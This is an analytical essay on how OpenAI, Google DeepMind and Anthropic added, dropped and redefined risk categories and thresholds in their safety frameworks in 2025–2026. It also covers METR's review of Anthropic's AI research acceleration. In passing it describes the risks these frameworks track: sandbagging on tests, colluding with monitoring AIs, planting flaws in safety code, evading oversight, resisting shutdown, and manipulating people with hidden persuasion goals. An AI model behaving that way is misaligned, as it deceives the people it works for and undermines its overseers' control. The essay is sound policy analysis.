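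Executives' statements are most useful for learning what a company's leaders want, or want others to believe they want. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic's October roadmap included a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps the company had taken towards them. The essay confirms that the roadmap item had the chief executive's support. It is weak evidence of any particular test result, because a leader could favour slower development based on public trends alone.

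The roadmap item and the essay may also stem from the same company decision. If so, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two, and counting them separately would make a reader too confident. The same problem arises whenever a framework, a system card and a research post come from one company. An account from someone outside the company, such as an independent evaluator with access to the model, would add more than another company document.

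## Risk categories added and dropped at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework. Five months later Google DeepMind added a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, to its own. Both companies sold advanced chatbots and could read the same public research on how well AI persuades people, so chatbots' abilities alone can't explain the difference. Readers can look for other explanations by comparing each change with what the company had already published and what it announced in the following months.

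### OpenAI's new list

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's framework had four tracked risk categories. Version 2, published on 15 April 2025, has three, plus five research categories. Most of the categories that look new came from splitting up old ones.

| Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked | – |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical still tracked; nuclear and radiological now a research category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information |
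| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication now research categories | Self-improvement is a distinct risk with its own tests; the threat analysis for the other two is immature |
| Persuasion | Removed | It doesn't fit the criteria for inclusion |
| No separate category | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards now research categories | They could weaken tests and safeguards for other risks |

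OpenAI had tracked AI self-improvement as part of model autonomy since the beta framework of December 2023, so its separate entry in April 2025 does not mean that the company had just begun to take automated research seriously. Under the beta, a model reached the High level if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks that were a significant step towards improving itself. One way to reach Critical was to conduct AI research fully autonomously. OpenAI warned that this could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system keeps improving itself in a runaway cycle.

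OpenAI changed its measure and now compares a model's effect on the company's research with a 2024 baseline. A model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

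OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. Since the faster pace is five times the original, this suggests that OpenAI counted the original step as taking about 20 weeks. That reveals a little about how the company measures its own progress, but it concerns models that OpenAI had already announced.

OpenAI said it split the old category partly because separate tests existed. Three months later it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an MIT database, lists the autonomy tests OpenAI ran on it. They included interview questions for research engineers, code changes from OpenAI's own projects, and PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce AI research papers. These tests measure what a model can do on set tasks, but not how much it speeds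 up a whole research team, which is how OpenAI defines the threshold.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The revision six months earlier had not clearly predicted these goals, because the beta had covered the same capability and neither version contained a target or a date. OpenAI had used the revision to explain how it would judge an automated researcher, and Altman later disclosed that the company was trying to build one.

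OpenAI's models didn't quickly meet the new category's threshold, either. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a blog post about the July 2025 launch, OpenAI did not consider the agent High in AI research. In *GPT-5.6 August update*, a 2026 system card, OpenAI listed cybersecurity and biology, but not self-improvement, as the areas in which it was treating its latest ChatGPT models as High.

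### What the research categories revealed

OpenAI's possible responses to each research category show what worried it. If a model sandbags, OpenAI may look for a test that overcomes the problem, or assume a conservative upper limit on what the model could do if it tried. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model might undermine safeguards by colluding with the AI systems that supervise it or by planting flaws in safety code. If a model with either of these last two capabilities is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI's possible response is to require evidence that the safeguards would still work.

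In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, only partly addressed whether the company had added these entries because it had seen such behaviour in its laboratory. "These are very much early glimmers," she said, adding that OpenAI wanted to understand them. But Axios noted that similar signs had appeared publicly a month earlier, in an Anthropic paper suggesting that language models plan more than they show and may misrepresent their reasoning. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI was studying these behaviours, but had little reason to think it had discovered something other companies had not.

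OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities, but its reasons don't depend on a new result about how much its models know. It wrote that a nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, which make success difficult, and that it couldn't study the risk properly without help from the government. It also wrote that nuclear risks were likely to be much more severe than radiological ones and that it would give them priority in its research, so dropping the category doesn't mean it considered them minor.

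### A forecast in biology

Biology remained a tracked category, and it was the area in which OpenAI next announced a change in its models' risk level. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that even its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, described additional safeguards and plans for a biodefence summit in July. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the company's first product with that classification for biological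 risk. OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way, according to the model's system card, *GPT-5*.

The forecast in the April revision came true in three months, at least by OpenAI's own classification. But the revision stated the forecast outright, so readers didn't have to infer it from a changed category. OpenAI had also already warned in February 2025, when it released its deep research tool, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

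The revision also changed how OpenAI would evaluate safeguards, which was less obvious but more useful for anticipating the launch. Under the beta, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and it planned to check this by running the same danger tests on the model with safeguards in place. In version 2, OpenAI called that approach flawed and promised separate Safeguards Reports, in which staff would list the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm and show how well the safeguards worked against each.

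OpenAI needed this kind of argument almost immediately. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that ChatGPT agent was the first system OpenAI called safe because of its safeguards, and not merely because it lacked dangerous capabilities. A reader in April could have guessed from the company's detailed rules for High models that it expected to release one soon. Part of the change also had a simpler explanation, since OpenAI acknowledged that its new reports paralleled ones in Anthropic's policy.

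The High rating was not a clear measurement of a new ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a "precautionary approach". The agent performed much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI both made the forecast and judged whether it had come true, so it could satisfy the forecast by becoming more cautious about uncertain results.

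"Soon" was also an imprecise prediction. The same passage mentioned cybersecurity, where OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026, ten months after the revision, and Astra as Critical that September.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The beta version of OpenAI's safety framework rated a model Medium for persuasion if its content was about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person. A model was High if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium.

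This rating makes the removal look suspicious. If OpenAI expected its next models to reach High, removing the category would let it release them without first using safeguards to bring the risk back down, as the old rules required. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, on a broader version of this concern. Bogen said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them.

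OpenAI said it removed persuasion because its framework covers severe harms and persuasion risks don't fit the criteria. But it had set almost the same bar for harm in 2023, when it wrote that Critical persuasion would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", so the definition of severe harm alone can't explain the removal. OpenAI may have decided that the worst cases were less plausible, or that persuasion failed another of its five criteria, but it didn't say which.

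One possible reason OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category is that it is hard to measure. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, said persuasion and manipulation are hard to evaluate before a model's release. The researcher also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to address them through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

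Measurement problems might explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it removed it altogether. OpenAI moved nuclear risk to its research categories, which exist partly for capabilities it can't yet measure rigorously. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI should at least have made persuasion a research category too.

OpenAI seems to have decided that other tools were better suited to persuasion risks. It wrote that many of the challenges needed solutions across society, and that it would rely on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework still covers some related concerns. The beta included tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion, while version 2 lists deception under undermining safeguards and social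 engineering under long-range autonomy.

Dropping the persuasion category showed that OpenAI had changed what it would test, but not how persuasive its unreleased models were. It also made the suspicious explanation for the change harder to check, because OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion under its framework before release, and later system cards would not show whether a model had reached the old High level.

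### Harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the main risks in the company's first framework as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can consistently and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in specific high-stakes situations by interacting with them, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

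Google labelled the level exploratory, said research on the subject was at an early stage and warned that it might change the level substantially. It recommended fairly modest security for models that reached the level, partly because it expected the harm to develop slowly and thought society could defend itself. These details do not suggest that Google was rushing to contain a danger it had just found.

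According to Flynn and colleagues, the new level put into practice Google DeepMind's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, which included a 2024 classification of the mechanisms involved. When a reporter asked what Google was doing about the danger, a company representative disclosed that it had developed a new set of tests, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*.

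Google DeepMind first reported results from these tests later in 2025, with its Gemini 3 Pro model. In March 2026 it published a fuller account, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which describes nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them, for at least five exchanges. In one condition the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards the participants rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it, first by committing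 in principle and then by committing money.

The model could change both beliefs and behaviour. It used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told it to, but Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's announcement of the study, King (2026) added that the model was least effective on health topics and warned that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict what happens outside it.

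The wording of the threshold closely matches the design of these studies. It refers to beliefs and behaviour, specific high-stakes contexts, and change during interactions. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier experiments had focused mainly on public policy and had measured changes in belief but not behaviour. A careful reader in September 2025 might therefore have guessed that Google was testing conversations with real people on several subjects, and asking them to act as well as give opinions. That inference is easier to draw in hindsight, and the representative's statement left little to guess.

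King connected the study to both the new capability level and the tests of Gemini 3 Pro, but did not report that the model had reached that level. The sequence therefore suggests that Google added the category because it had found a way to measure manipulation. The revision revealed a little about the company's research methods and almost nothing about its models' capabilities.

### Opposite decisions about similar capabilities

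The companies disagree partly over definitions. OpenAI's old category covered any content that persuades people. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as the harmful kind of persuasion, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. On this view, giving someone good evidence is persuasion but not manipulation.

Persuasion and manipulation are harder to separate in an experiment. The researchers called their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because a participant might have changed their mind in response to honest arguments, manipulative tactics or both. A company could therefore use much the same study to test for either capability.

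The companies' approaches to testing may explain more. In version 2, OpenAI emphasized automated tests more because it was releasing improved models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Automated tests are poorly suited to measuring manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues argue that benchmarks are not sufficient, since an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, and simulated users may not react as people do. A company willing to recruit thousands of participants could measure something that automated tests would miss. OpenAI didn't give this as its reason, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

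Law may also have influenced the choice of risk categories. In version 3.0, Google referred to managing "systemic risk", a term from EU rules on AI, and the EU's code of practice also addresses harmful manipulation. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on legal compliance. OpenAI did not restore persuasion to its Preparedness Framework, which it still called the foundation of its approach.

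Public research gives no support for the idea that manipulation became less dangerous in April 2025. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cited by Akbulut and colleagues found that AI models could be more persuasive than political consultants and people paid to persuade. Yet treating each of these framework changes as news about AI capabilities would mean concluding that the danger fell that April, then rose in September and again the following May.

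### A near capability or a new test

A company that adds a category because it has a new test will probably call the category provisional and publish its methods, as Google did with manipulation. A company that expects a dangerous capability soon has more reason to set firm conditions for using the model and to prepare safeguards, as OpenAI did for biology in 2025 without adding a category. Changes in what a company must do may therefore be better evidence that a capability is near than changes in its list of risks.

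Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but not severe. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, concerns models that can discover details of the setting they are running in and get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level if Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" when it has no additional safeguards.

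Google's stealth level is a renamed version of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 from version 3.0 of its framework. The only change to the definition is that "discover" replaced "work out". The new name also drew on a term that was already public, since Google DeepMind researchers published tests for stealth and situational awareness in May 2025 and the company cited their paper in both versions of the framework. The level therefore need not be a response to alarming behaviour in an unreleased model, although it sounds like one.

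Google DeepMind's version 2.0, from February 2025, had already covered the broader concern of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. Axios led its report on version 3.0 with one form of that concern, the risk that a model might try to stop people from shutting it down. Version 3.0 added more detail on the dangers of models that can speed up AI research, including when the company uses them internally on a large scale.

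In version 3.1, Google changed its planned response to a model reaching the stealth level. The older text was "illustrative only", and Google set no conditions for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. It said it might use an automated system to monitor a model's written reasoning in high-stakes internal work. Under the new text, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from internal uses such as automating machine learning research. If it finds that risk unacceptable, it will apply more safeguards.

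This change from an illustration to an obligation is the strongest sign in version 3.1 that Google thought the capability might soon matter. Google may equally have decided that its tests and procedures were now good enough to support a firm rule. Flynn and colleagues wrote only that the new levels would help Google find and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, and the change log includes no reason for adding them.

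Google also merged its misalignment and machine learning research risk categories into one. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's team, suggested that Google did this because the two risks arise in similar ways and need similar safeguards. Google's text supports this, since it treats the stealth level as a baseline and the automated research levels as points at which misalignment could become more dangerous. The merger therefore looks like a tidier way to organise existing concerns.

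The deletion of Google's Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 is harder to interpret. In version 3.0, this level covered models that might undermine human control even while Google was monitoring their outputs, including their written reasoning. Google said it was researching how to respond to such models. The level is missing from version 3.1, and the change log mentions only the merger. This doesn't show that Google had solved the problem. It may have thought that its levels for automated research covered the same danger, or that it couldn't yet write a useful rule.

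The other new level, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, is even less informative. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, its definition differs from that of the existing critical level only in referring to "significant" instead of "severe" harm, and Google doesn't explain where the boundary lies. Google also raised its recommended security for all three kinds of misuse at once, which a single private finding about biology, cyberattack or manipulation is unlikely to explain.

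The same analysis criticised the stealth level as vague and said it was unclear which tests Google would use. A threshold based on what a company "cannot rule out" is also ambiguous. A model can reach it because it is highly capable, or because the company's tests are too weak to show that it isn't. A later announcement that a Gemini model had reached the level would therefore not be enough to show that Google had foreseen the capability in April 2026. Readers would also need the test results, and preferably an earlier model's results on the same tests.

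## Thresholds and security rules rewritten at Anthropic

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed which risks they list, but Anthropic's most informative revisions were narrower. It changed a footnote about employees who might steal a model and redefined two capability thresholds. It usually made these changes shortly before it had to apply the new wording.

### A footnote and a release eight days apart

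On 14 May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which changed one rule in ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that none of its models yet needed. The rule concerned insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

Under version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised protection only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from employees who can't get into the systems that process model weights. Employees who have standing access to those systems, or who can request temporary access, count as sophisticated risks, and ASL-3 no longer requires protection against them.

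A suspicious reader would say that Anthropic was about to miss its own standard and lowered it just in time. The new definition gives this reading some support because it excludes the employees best placed to steal a model, those who can reach the systems that run it. In October 2024, Anthropic had planned to end persistent high-level access to weights and to grant temporary access only with another employee's approval. Under the new footnote, even employees with temporary access fall outside the standard.

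Anthropic defended the change in its change log, arguing that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 depends much on insider theft. One danger is that large numbers of people with basic training could use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards across many questions, than through theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model, so insiders added little to the risk. The other danger is that an AI system doing research inside the company sabotages the work, which it could do without anyone stealing its weights.

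These reasons are coherent and explain why Anthropic considered the change harmless, but they don't explain why it made the change that week. They would have applied equally well on 31 March 2025, when Anthropic issued version 2.1 with the old footnote. Staff were probably checking the company's controls against the standard before declaring that they met it, and found a mismatch. The revision doesn't show whether the controls were too weak or Anthropic had promised too much in the footnote.

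The main text of version 2.1 already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic through "insider compromise", so excluding all state-compromised insiders mostly brought the footnote into line with it. The change loosened the requirements mainly for threats from employees with access who act without a government behind them.

Readers could infer more about the release date than about the company's security, because Anthropic had little reason to correct a footnote in a standard it didn't expect to use soon. Version 2.1 had contained a similar hint. Its main purpose was to add or clarify thresholds for which ASL-3 would be insufficient, and Anthropic's rules required it to add any such thresholds when it upgraded a model to ASL-3. A reader who connected this rule with the revision could have guessed that an ASL-3 model was close, even though Anthropic still wrote in May that all its models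 needed only the lower standard. Opus 4 was released 52 days after version 2.1.

### Four definitions of automated research

In October 2024, Anthropic set its first threshold for AI research, which covered models that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1 split this into two levels. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. The higher level, AI R&D-5, was for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress as a whole.

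The lower level lasted less than a year. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic warned that this level was becoming hard to rule out, and that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which had no such level. The new policy also dropped the company's commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, a change Anthropic attributed to a collective action problem among AI developers.

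Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, so removing the threshold just as it became hard to rule out is weaker evidence of evasion than it may seem. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which the company had introduced in May 2025, and a written case that the risk from models pursuing their own aims was acceptably low. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for all clearly more capable models. Version 3.0 required broader risk reports on an ongoing basis and added a separate threshold for sabotage.

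After February, Anthropic no longer had to say whether its models could do a junior researcher's job. The public lost a useful marker, because that ability is easier to picture than a change in the pace of AI progress. Readers didn't need to infer that the company was near the old threshold, though, because Anthropic had said so before removing it.

Anthropic kept the higher level but redefined it several times. The table compares the wording in the older policy and version 3.0 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the current version, 3.4.

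| Version | What meets the threshold | Does a forecast count? | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 (31 March 2025) | One year's growth in effective compute equals two years' growth at the baseline rate | Yes: "observed or projected" | Average for early 2018 to early 2024 |
| 3.0 (24 February 2026) | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Not stated | Progress in 2018–2024 |
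| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, or models could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost | Yes: "observe or expect" | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (8 July 2026) | As in 3.1, but the trend must seem likely to cause further acceleration | Yes: "observe or expect" | The same expected rate, and also the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much |

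The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met before any model has doubled the pace of progress. They entered the text in version 3.1, three months before the July revision. Anthropic had also counted projections from March 2025 until it replaced the policy in February 2026, so explicit wording about forecasts was missing for only 37 days.

The older versions show that the new words in April mostly restored a rule Anthropic had written a year earlier, so they are weak evidence that the company had started to expect a doubling.

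### How the doubling test works

In version 2.1, Anthropic measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power and better methods into one number. If effective compute grows 10-fold, models improve as much as they would from 10 times as much training compute with the old methods. Anthropic estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after initial training contributed a further factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year.

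Because growth compounds, doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly multiple. Two years at 35-fold a year give 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. In a simpler example from a footnote in version 3.1, computing power grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold.

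Anthropic added this example because readers pointed out an ambiguity in version 3.0. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement, and noted that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results.

The same example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose AI tools double the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3-fold to 9-fold a year, while computing power still grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 27-fold, which is one and a half times the original rate. To reach the 81-fold threshold without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, three times their original rate. A company could double the pace of its algorithmic research and remain well short of the threshold.

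By the summer, a threshold based on productivity might have been much easier to cross. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic figures showing that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Merged code is a crude measure of research productivity, but these figures would have made it hard to deny that productivity had doubled.

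In version 3.1 Anthropic also required it to be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff or computing power. If computing power grew 27-fold in a year and algorithms still improved 3-fold, the combined gain would be 81-fold, but the threshold would not be met.

According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used version 3.1's definition when it assessed that model, also in April. As with the insider footnote, the timing suggests that Anthropic settles its wording shortly before relying on it.

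### The July revision raised the bar

In version 3.4, Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet in two ways. Progress now has to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. The trend must also seem "likely to lead" to further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to it. The change log lists no revision of this threshold in versions 3.2 or 3.3, so both changes appear to date from July.

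The second baseline matters if progress would otherwise be slowing. Suppose Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI helped much was 9-fold a year. Suppose also that the easy gains have since run out, so that the pace would now be only 3-fold without AI, and that AI tools restore it to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two years of 3-fold progress multiply to 9-fold. This would meet version 3.1's test of speed but not version 3.4's, because progress is no faster than its earlier peak.

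Anthropic described almost exactly this case in the change log, explaining that if AI's contribution merely offsets a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect the pace to stay the same. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

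The reason makes sense, but the timing again invites suspicion. Version 3.4, which made the threshold harder to meet, took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which Anthropic would judge itself against it in its next risk report. The company's publication schedule partly explains the timing. Anthropic had published a risk report in February and owed another within six months, so it had to settle any problem with the definition by about then.

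Anthropic was also under outside pressure to explain its reasoning better. In May, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, and in a post introducing the review, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report. Anthropic said only that the issues behind the July revision had "come up in discussion", so it isn't clear whether METR had raised them.

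The case described in the change log may be the most revealing part of the revision. The distinction between the two baselines hardly matters while AI adds little to research. Anthropic felt it had to settle the point, which suggests that someone in the discussion thought AI's contribution was already large enough to affect the answer, or could soon be.

### What Anthropic reported in August

In the risk report it published on 14 August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Part of the difficulty was that the company's clearest tests had saturated, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, meaning that models already scored too high for the tests to measure further gains.

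The risk report also disclosed an internal system called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared to be more powerful than the company's best Mythos model, and Anthropic had no plan to release it. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

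No one could have identified Model 2 from the policy alone. In May, Anthropic had refined its rules on when to publish a separate analysis of an individual model, including an internal one. But its February policy had already required risk reports to cover internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, so the May change was weak evidence that a new model of this kind existed.

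Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition contained a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. The edition answered the threshold question directly and described the company's doubts fairly candidly, but it didn't show how close the answer had been.

### What METR saw in the private version

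METR read a private version of the same risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

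On 5 November METR published two assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low. But it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which METR regards as an early warning.

The other assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

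METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The estimate relied on an index that Anthropic had adapted from the research group Epoch AI to track its models' capabilities.

| METR's estimate of the current pace | Times the earlier rate |
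| --- | --- |
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The choice matters because 1.4 is well short of a doubling.

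METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Version 3.4 requires the pace to be double both the earlier rate and the rate Anthropic would have reached without AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. On this rough calculation, Anthropic had come close to doubling its earlier rate, but its pace was only about 1.6 times what it would have been without AI.

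In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) disagreed, arguing from METR's findings and Anthropic's definition that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. The disagreement is reasonable because METR's range is wide and the definition calls for many judgements.

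Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

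### How the threshold came to be met

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the core business plan in the prospectus as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. The prospectus was therefore a far more direct guide to the company's research direction than the threshold had been.

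In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its assessments three days later. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in a system card that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 met the threshold. The next day, in the determination that Zinner reported, it declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress.

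Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to a firm determination in eight days without changing its policy. METR's assessments came out in between, but nothing published shows that they prompted the determination. Anthropic may have reached it through its own review, and its lawyers may have wanted the disclosure updated before the share sale.

The policy allows for both the system card and the filing, though they seem to conflict. Version 3.0 tied the threshold to what "a model" could do. From version 3.1 on, Anthropic can also meet it through the observed or expected pace of progress across the company, even if no existing model qualifies.

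This leaves a gap in the rules. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of its expected pace, it isn't clear which model, if any, counts as highly capable. The company could still commission a review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one since April. The Next Web noted that the trust had not done so by August.

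### The weapons threshold

Anthropic's other redefinition followed a similar course in less time. Version 3.3, from 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", but gave little indication of what had been wrong with the old wording.

| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
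| What the model does | Significantly helps people create, obtain or deploy such weapons | Substitutes for scarce experts in developing new weapons |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

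To meet the revised threshold, a model has to do much more for its users, replacing a world-leading specialist rather than just being significantly helpful. But a weapon no longer has to threaten harm far beyond that of the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic also clarified the comparison by asking what the team could have done with the best AI models of 2023.

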